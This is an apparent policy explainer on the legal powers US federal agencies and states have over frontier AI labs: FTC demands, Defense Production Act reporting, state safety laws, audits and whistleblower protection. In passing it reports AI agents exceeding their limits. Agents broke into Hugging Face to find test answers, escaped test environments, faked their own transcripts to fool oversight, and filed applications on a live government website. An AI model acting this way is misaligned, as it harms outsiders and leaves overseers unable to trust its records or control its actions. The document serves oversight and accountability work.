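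Customers who distrust a lab can stop buying from it, but bystanders can neither opt out nor negotiate terms in advance. Lawsuits help only if the victims know who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. Most victims of the summer's incidents noticed nothing until a lab told them, and no company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic. On this view, the public needs some say over a lab's precautions before anything goes wrong.

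Endangering the public may not be enough to make an AI lab a public-interest institution, because many ordinary businesses also endanger strangers. A haulage firm's lorry can kill a pedestrian, and a chemical plant can poison a river. Governments respond with liability, compulsory insurance and safety rules, but they don't treat these firms as public institutions or give citizens a right to read their board papers. If AI labs are dangerous in the same way, they need rules for the dangerous activity and no special status.

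This reply succeeds as an objection to calling AI labs public-interest institutions, but it is compatible with a great deal of scrutiny. An inspector can test a lorry's brakes at the roadside, whereas the evidence about an unreleased model is on the lab's own computers. Nuclear power is a closer comparison than haulage because an accident could cost more than the operator owns. Private companies own many US nuclear plants, but the government licenses the plants and stations inspectors at them. The risk of harm to outsiders can therefore justify intrusive inspection of a private business without requiring it to adopt a public mission or serve every customer.

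### Proposals that go further

Moini would require large private labs to publish what listed companies publish, including audited accounts, major contracts and governance details. US securities law already requires some unlisted companies to report, depending mainly on how many shareholders they have. A company generally must register once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who do not qualify as accredited (broadly, wealthy or expert) investors. Most employees with shares do not count. A lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars can stay below those numbers, so Moini would add triggers such as valuation or revenue. She says this needs no new statute, but Congress set the current thresholds by statute and would probably have to add the new ones.

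Moini considers the objection that large private companies such as Cargill and Mars have kept their books closed without harming the country. She answers that neither is becoming part of how most other businesses operate. Stock-market listings may make the proposal less urgent. OpenAI filed preliminary papers in June 2026, the last of three AI companies to move toward a listing, according to AP (2026). Even with a listing, investors may not learn enough about who controls the company. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, want the Securities and Exchange Commission to delay OpenAI's listing, or attach conditions to it, until the company explains the risks of its structure. They point out that the foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board.

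Financial disclosure would reveal little about safety, as Moini accepts. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had been publicly traded for years before it built Gemini, yet Google confirmed Gemini's three break-ins only when a newspaper reported them.

Caputo would give safety groups inside AI labs the safeguards of independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The board would have to approve appointments, members would be protected against removal, and their funding would not depend on the company's growth. In 2024, when he wrote, OpenAI's leadership appointed the members of its Safety Advisory Group, who judged whether a model was too dangerous. They served one-year terms and had no protection against dismissal. The chief executive therefore controlled the people whose reports the board relied on to keep him in check.

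Later events support his diagnosis. OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face break-in, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Duball cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company also dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive material. If Caputo's protections had covered them, the company would have had to justify the dismissals to someone outside its management.

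Caputo concedes that independent safety staff would slow a company down, and that American courts have been turning against independent agencies in government for much the same reason. A bigger difficulty is that a lab can usually withdraw the protections it grants such staff. Caputo thinks external regulation would still be necessary.

Nationalisation would end private control of the labs. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Partial public ownership has support across party lines. In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take shares in leading labs, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further than the plan under discussion, in which OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund (Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Shares would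 give the public part of the profits, but they would also give the government a financial reason to regulate the companies leniently.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* considers a sudden takeover unlikely. It expects the US government to increase its control in stages while the labs remain in private hands, starting with compulsory reporting, then a say over releases, then secure facilities and priority access for the state. Seizure would become a serious option only if those steps failed or a crisis struck, and it would raise disputes over compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution that courts could not settle quickly. The article also warns that under state ownership, a Chinese or American lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind.

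Adam Thierer objects on principle in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every revolution in information technology has brought calls for central control in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it cannot show that the danger is exaggerated this time.

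Public ownership might also reduce what the public knows. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the dispute became public. If the lab were state-owned, the same dispute could be between two government offices, and officials could classify it.

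## What can American federal agencies demand from an AI lab?

No US statute puts a federal agency in charge of frontier AI labs. To get information from a lab, officials have to use powers that Congress granted for other purposes, such as protecting consumers or equipping the armed forces. The FTC has the most useful of these powers.

### How a civil investigative demand works

A civil investigative demand can compel a company to hand over documents, answer written questions or testify under oath. Before the FTC can send one, its commissioners must pass a resolution authorising compulsory demands on the subject in question. One resolution can cover a whole field. In November 2023 the commissioners approved a ten-year resolution for products and services that use AI or claim to. Staff can then draft a demand to any company in the field, and the demand needs only one commissioner's signature.

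The demand must describe the conduct under investigation, the law that may apply and the material the company has to provide. The FTC does not need evidence of a violation before issuing one. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate just to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. The FTC could demand a lab's logs of test runs, engineers' messages about a warning, or drafts of a system card. It could not use a demand to make the lab run new tests on a model or to station inspectors there.

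The company's lawyers then meet FTC staff, normally within two weeks, to negotiate what the company will produce and when. If the company still objects, it can petition the Commission to quash or narrow the demand. The petition is due within 20 days of receiving the demand, or by the deadline for answering if that is sooner. The Commission, which issued the demand, also rules on the petition, and it considers only objections that the company raised with staff. Petitions normally go on the public record, which deters companies that want to keep an investigation quiet.

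The FTC cannot fine a company for ignoring a demand, so it has to ask a court to enforce it. The court will usually do so, subject to some constitutional limits, if the investigation is within the agency's authority and the material is reasonably relevant. A determined lab could use this process to delay for months, although destroying records in the meantime could be a crime.

The public cannot use freedom-of-information requests to get material that the FTC obtains this way, so outsiders usually see it only if the agency brings a case.

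### Orders that need no suspect

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency question companies for a study.

| | Civil investigative demand | 6(b) order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To investigate possible violations | To study how companies operate |
| What the company provides | Documents, written answers, sworn testimony | Written reports and answers |
| If the company refuses | A court order, then contempt | A court order, and about $700 a day once the company is 30 days in default |
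| What the public usually sees | Nothing, unless the FTC brings a case | A report by FTC staff, without trade secrets |

The FTC has used these orders on AI companies twice. In January 2024 it questioned Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about the big cloud companies' investments in AI developers, and its staff published a report a year later. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions. The second study dealt more directly with safety, because the FTC asked how the companies tested for and monitored harm to children and teenagers.

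The FTC's power to order reports comes closer to supervision than any other federal power over labs. The statute allows "annual or special" reports, so the FTC could ask every frontier lab each year about agents that had exceeded their limits, without accusing any lab of wrongdoing. Agencies need approval from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more companies, but there may be fewer than ten frontier labs. The process is slow for a field that changes as much in a year as AI does, and the penalty for failing to report, $700 a day, is too small to matter to a lab. The FTC also cannot use a study to order a lab to change anything.

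### What the FTC would have to prove

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions, but it does not have to show intent. The FTC can therefore sue a lab that tells customers it runs certain safeguards when it does not, even if no law required those safeguards. A lab that promises nothing faces little risk of such a case, so strict enforcement could encourage labs to make their safety frameworks vaguer.

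Unfairness does not depend on what the company promised. The FTC must show three things:

- The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Suppose a lab's agent breaks into a business that has never bought anything from the lab, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The business has to pay for an investigation and repairs, which is an injury. The lab might argue that a technology company is not a "consumer". The FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers, and at least one federal court has agreed, but a large firm with its own security team is a harder case. The FTC could then point to the injury to the firm's users, if the agent took their passwords or data.

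The victim does not have to be a customer. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a website liable for letting fraudsters create cheques on other people's bank accounts. Many of the account holders had never dealt with it, but the court found that the website had caused their losses by producing the cheques without properly verifying who was authorised to draw on the accounts. If a lab's own AI agent did the damage, the lab would find it harder than the website did to blame somebody else.

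The second element is easy to prove, since a business can hardly avoid a test it does not know about. On the third, the lab would argue that testing a model's hacking skills helps protect everyone. That is true, but the FTC could define the unfair practice more narrowly, as running such a test with an open internet connection and nobody watching. The open connection benefited no one, and the labs have already admitted that they missed warnings and that their monitoring was incomplete.

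A case over an actual break-in therefore looks feasible. A case over a catastrophe that has not happened would be much harder, because the injury must at least be "likely". In a 2016 decision against LabMD, a medical laboratory with poor data security, the FTC reasoned that a small chance of a very large injury could be enough. A federal appeals court suspended the order that year and doubted that "likely" could cover something improbable. In 2018 the court threw out the order because its terms were too vague to enforce, without settling what "likely" means. The danger that a particular model will help someone start a pandemic is likewise improbable but enormous, so Section 5 suits the summer's break-ins better than the risks for which labs write their safety frameworks.

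Even if the FTC wins a case, it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can get an order to stop the practice, with penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks the order.

Settlements can go further. In 2012 Facebook agreed to independent assessments of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that settlement. Similar terms would put a lab under something close to supervision, but their value would depend on the assessor. The accounting firm PwC judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for a period when Facebook knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

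### The FTC's investigations of the labs

The FTC first investigated OpenAI in 2023. In a 20-page demand, which the *Washington Post* published that July, the agency asked about false statements that ChatGPT had made about real people and about a bug that had exposed some users' payment details. The agency had brought no public charges by the time it began investigating the company again.

On 30 September 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety risks from their products (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have been the original reason. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called the investigation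 the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI.

On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and for marketing materials. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering deception as well as unfairness. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

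The FTC had also planned from the start to make executives testify. On 26 October, in the latest publicly known step, it sent testimony demands to Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that individuals at other AI companies received them too, according to an FTC spokesperson who did not name the companies. Testimony can fill gaps that documents leave. For example, an investigator could ask who saw a warning and why nobody acted on it.

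The investigation also covers METR, one of the outside organisations that OpenAI allowed to study its models after the Hugging Face attack. An FTC official confirmed this in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). METR is a nonprofit, and Section 5 does not apply to most nonprofits, but the FTC can demand documents from anyone who may hold relevant information. At the end of October, the agency was still planning to send demands to more organisations. METR's records could show what an outsider found and what the lab did about it. However, labs may share less with evaluators once they expect the material to reach an investigator.

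Walker reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thinks AI companies are trying to frighten the public into supporting rules that would act as a "moat" against smaller competitors. Anthropic warned investors that its position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Reports under the Defense Production Act

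A president can direct federal agencies, but needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose duties on a private company. For about a year, the federal government used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require safety reports from AI developers. The Act is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. Section 705 lets the president demand information needed to administer the Act, including for studies of industry's capabilities. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

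President Biden relied on this Act in an executive order of October 2023. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure California later adopted, had to tell the government about:

- their training plans
- how they protected the training process and the model's weights
- the results of their safety tests.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel reports to the Commerce Department. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finished the rule.

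The scheme covered models before release and required no suspicion of wrongdoing. It did little to inform the public, because the Act protects confidential business information. Critics objected that a law about defence supplies could not support general oversight of AI safety, and no court settled the question. A president could try to revive the scheme without a new statute, provided that Section 705, which expires unless Congress renews it, is in force.

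### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has mostly relied on agreements with AI companies. On 29 September 2026, leading companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI.) Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, counts six frontier developers in the arrangement. The signatories endorsed independent audits and precautions against cyber, biological and chemical threats, but Walker found the rules similar to what the companies were already doing.

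The accord is not legally binding. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump has called it "morally binding". The accord might still matter in court, because the FTC could try to treat a public pledge as a claim that consumers relied on.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 October, the task force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed visa applications on a live government website.

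Reports disagree about the legal status of this message. Stan calls it a warning, which is more accurate than the two stronger descriptions. Curi's article of 15 October calls it an "industry-wide mandate". AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) goes further and describes a binding regulatory mechanism, although it also reports that the administration had specified no enforcement process or penalties. Stan quotes the leaders as saying that delay, inadequate correction and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". That threat names no statute, deadline or penalty, and the administration has publicly named none since.

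Ignoring the warning would not in itself break the law, but companies may comply to avoid annoying officials who have other powers. Ferguson's FTC sent its demands five days after the warning, and Michael's department buys technology from AI companies. The government could also require incident reporting in its contracts. Defence contractors already have 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect certain military information. Such a clause would be enforceable, but only against labs that want the government as a customer.

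At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan. Michael is to design a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

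Daws also reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, thinks self-regulation can work if the government and others take part. FINRA, which polices stockbrokers, is a well-known example, but federal law requires most brokers to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. An AI body without a statute behind it could do little to a lab that left.

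### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October, NIST (the federal standards agency), CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and the NSA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for labs to handle incidents in which an AI agent acts on its own. Much of the advice corresponds to what went wrong in the summer. It advises labs to restrict agents' network access to an approved list where possible, to expect agents to often find and exploit security mistakes, and to set up a channel through which outsiders can report an incident. The last three practices are to coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

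The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that breach the explicit or implied limits set by its operator. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so a model that obeys a hacker's hidden commands has not caused a control incident. The guidance also has a category for near-misses, which are events that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

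This definition covers more than cybersecurity incidents. An agent could cause an incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or contacting strangers without permission. The false tip to Philadelphia's police would probably qualify. Events that never leave the lab could also qualify, because an incident "may or may not affect an external party". The unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in May would count as at least a near-miss.

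The guidance is weakest on what counts as "significant". NIST, NSA and CISA leave a common severity scale to future work and tell each organisation to set its own criteria, so the labs still lack a shared standard. The government's descriptions also vary. In its press release of 20 October, the NSA described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", which could exclude some of the internal cases that the guidance includes.

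The agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices, but a lab that does not adopt them faces no penalty. The document may matter more in litigation, because a lab that ignored a cheap precaution recommended by three federal agencies would struggle to argue that the benefits of its conduct outweighed the harm.

### From threats to leniency

In October, the administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). By mid-November, however, the Super Intelligence Force was urging federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer, for companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (2026). Officials reportedly thought the existing standards for taking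 action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

This account rests on an unnamed official's description of a closed meeting rather than a published order, so it is unclear which incidents would qualify, how quickly a company would have to report them, or whether the FTC's current investigation would be affected. Ferguson attended the meeting, but a recommendation does not oblige his agency to drop the investigation.

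Aviation offers a good precedent for the idea. Since the 1970s, American pilots who report their own unintentional violations within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents do not qualify. The scheme works partly because NASA has no power to punish pilots.

Federal leniency would protect AI labs less than it protects pilots. An agency can decide not to use its own powers, but it cannot stop a state attorney general, a foreign regulator or an injured business from suing. So Hoefer's concern that candid reports become evidence would remain. Only Congress could give broader protection, and it would have to decide what victims should give up in exchange for better reporting.

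### Tests by consent

CAISI, the government's AI testing and standards centre, has no compulsory powers, so it cannot subpoena a lab, demand a model or block a release. It is part of NIST, which writes standards and does not regulate. Its access to models depends on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute. An executive order of June 2026 provides for CAISI and the NSA to test models before release, but this too is voluntary, according to Emergent.

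CAISI has staff who can test a model themselves, but only with the lab's permission. The FTC can compel a lab to hand over information, but it mainly gets the lab's own records, including results of tests that the lab designed. The 2023 order partly addressed this problem by making companies send their test results to the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, but the government still had no right to run its own tests.

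### Congress and the stock market

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject on which Congress could legislate. Refusing to comply is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a civil lawsuit to enforce a subpoena can take years. The majority party controls most subpoenas. Other members can only request information, so Anthropic could leave one of the August letter's questions, about its test environments, unanswered. Committees also hold hearings with willing witnesses, which can build support for a law but don't force a lab to hand over documents. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson told two House Oversight subcommittees that Congress needed to lead in strengthening institutions against AI-enabled cyberattacks.

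Securities law can make a lab disclose information that a safety regulator never requested. A company that offers shares to the public must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and investors can sue over omissions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, has about 94 pages of risk factors. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it had put off training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its defences against theft. Anthropic also gave details of test break-ins that lasted between 10 and 34 hours, in one of which a model viewed someone's personal data. The filing also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But these rules are meant to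 protect investors. Listed companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, but the rule concerns attacks on their own systems, so a lab might not have to report that its agent broke into somebody else's.

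## What can American states demand from an AI lab?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring frontier AI labs to publish safety documents and report certain incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, while New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. State attorneys general also have older powers to investigate any company that may have misled consumers, and are already using them to investigate OpenAI.

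### Three similar laws

New York and Illinois copied much of California's text. New York amended its law in March 2026, partly to match California's definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states also adopted California's thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and, for most duties, $500 million in yearly revenue.

A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. California's SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" these subjects. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a little stricter, requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety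 Measures Act* (SB 315) keeps California's wording but adds an outside audit.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Must publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
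| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the lab has good reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

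Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalties in the table apply only to large developers. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the company includes it there. The company can change the framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

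An early dispute showed how much depends on a framework's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with its level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work alone for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. No penalty under SB 53 has become public since.

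### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

The three laws define, in almost identical words, a critical safety incident as any of four events. The July break-in at Hugging Face does not clearly match any of them.

- **Access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, that "results in death or bodily injury".** The agents were looking for the answers to a test, and they injured nobody.
- **"Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".** A catastrophic risk can involve a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The agents did both. But the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nothing known about the break-in comes close.
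- **"Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".** OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt.
- **A model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring.** This is the closest match, though the clause has two further conditions.

The Institute for Law & AI reports in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that some of the agents successfully faked their own transcripts, the records OpenAI would use to check on them. That looks like a deceptive technique. The clause excludes behaviour during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

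The deception must also happen in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could have mounted a real defence here by arguing that a break-in at one company is far from a billion-dollar disaster. A critic could answer that a model which escapes its test environment and hides its tracks has shown the abilities that would make a disaster possible. The Institute for Law & AI thinks developers cannot judge this with confidence. It also notes that public data do not confirm whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack exceeded 10^26 operations. If it did not, the duty to report would depend on what the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done.

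Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. That seems right, because most of the other incidents fit it even less. In the Medicare case, for example, OpenAI has not described any deception of its own staff. If the breach had counted, New York's rule would have required a report by mid-August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

The narrow definition's one advantage is that it limits the number of reports. Labs were examining tens of thousands of odd episodes in September, and a small state office could not deal with a report on each. But the definition also excludes rare, serious events in which nobody is injured, such as a foreign government stealing a frontier model's weights.

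California may widen its definition of a reportable incident. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a list of observable events that labs would have to report whether or not they caused harm, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack by itself or getting around its developer's controls. All the summer's break-ins would probably qualify, although the false tip to Philadelphia's police might not. The institute would also require labs to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without that requirement, a wider definition would do little to prevent delays like the months that passed before the labs noticed anything.

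### What officials can do with a report

An incident report can be very short. It must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain" description. California and New York also ask whether the lab was using the model internally. OpenAI's voluntary report on Hugging Face contained far more than the states require.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports and may pass them to other parts of government, but the Institute for Law & AI found nothing in SB 53 that lets the office demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation. None of the three laws lets officials enter a lab, test a model or block a release. The summaries of risk from internal use cover only the assessments that the lab chooses to carry out, so a lab can disclose less by assessing less.

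New York has the most room to expand its powers. Its new office, DIGIT, can write rules requiring more information, including what happened after an incident, without going back to the legislature. It also decides what labs must put in the disclosure statement they file to register. No large developer may operate a frontier model in New York without filing one. This requirement is weaker than a licence, since the Act gives DIGIT no power to reject a lab because its models are dangerous, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

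It is unclear how much DIGIT will be able to do at first. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Large developers will pay its running costs, so its budget need not depend on how much the legislature grants it. In November, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, created a separate unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

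Matias and Zhang point out that when a developer publishes a model's weights, other people run the model on their own machines, and the developer may never learn what went wrong. More staff would not solve this problem, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to the companies that deploy models.

The public will see very little of this information. All three states exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests and will publish only anonymised totals. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the state has received any reports. New York's first summary follows in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029.

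### Illinois's annual audits

From 2028, Illinois requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance with the state's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The law firm Latham & Watkins found no equivalent in California or New York. New York's legislature originally passed a bill that required annual audits and gave state officials the unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final law contains neither provision. The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

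The lab chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published. The lab may require the auditor to read documents at the lab and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any significant departures from the rules and assess the lab's internal controls, including whether compliance staff have enough authority.

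Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state gets the redacted copy too. Even if officials ask for the full report, the Act allows the lab to remove trade secrets and security details. An attorney general who suspected the lab had removed too much would probably need a subpoena.

The audit tests whether a lab complies with its framework, not whether the framework is any good, so a lab that promised little and kept its word could pass. But an auditor could have caught a broken promise like Anthropic's missing biological-weapons filters. Few firms have experience with this work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculated that the 2028 start date gave the field about a year and a half to develop the expertise.

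### Protection for whistleblowers

Enforcement will often depend on employees. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without audits, the attorney general must rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and suspicion to discover violations.

SB 53 bans labs from punishing or silencing an employee who reports a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large labs must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported the problem. Illinois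 offers similar protection and also lets employees report to its emergency management agency.

These special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The law also does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, so it might not have helped the three OpenAI safety employees who reportedly lost their jobs for sharing confidential information with evaluators. New York's Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general law protects employees and many contractors who report a substantial danger to public safety.

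### Attorneys general and the suits against OpenAI

A state attorney general can question a lab without an AI law. Every state bans deceptive business practices, and attorneys general can generally demand documents and testimony before they sue. California's attorney general can do so without evidence of a violation, as the FTC can, because the state's Supreme Court followed *Morton Salt* in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). The Institute for Law & AI accepts that these general powers can cover AI incidents, though it wants the state's Office of Emergency Services to have powers of its own.

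Some state consumer laws are stronger than the FTC's. California can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law, even the first, and a court can count every person deceived as a separate violation. Misleading 400 people could therefore lead to a $1 million penalty, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. New York recently extended its consumer law to cover unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones (Orrick, 2026). Its attorney general could now argue that a badly secured hacking test was unfair, regardless of what the lab had promised.

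Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

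If the cases go ahead, the states can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. They could ask for OpenAI's tests of how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users, its counts of such conversations, and staff warnings that executives read before a release. They could also question those executives under oath. Evidence about biological weapons or the Hugging Face attack would be harder to get, because it has little to do with these cases. California's separate November suit concerns safety claims and risks to the public, so it may allow broader questions.

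Judges often let companies keep such material confidential, at least until trial. But state lawsuits have sometimes made a whole industry's files public. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies gave the public access to tens of millions of pages of internal documents, including nicotine research that the companies had kept to themselves.

### One national rule or many state rules

Congress could preempt state AI laws, replacing them with a single federal law. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have called for national standards, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). A lab usually offers the same model in every state, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, even though people in the other states have no vote on them. The federal government also has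 classified intelligence and specialist testers that states lack.

So far the three laws conflict very little. A lab could publish one framework for all of them and meet every incident deadline by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The burden will grow if California rewrites its definition while New York adds its own rules.

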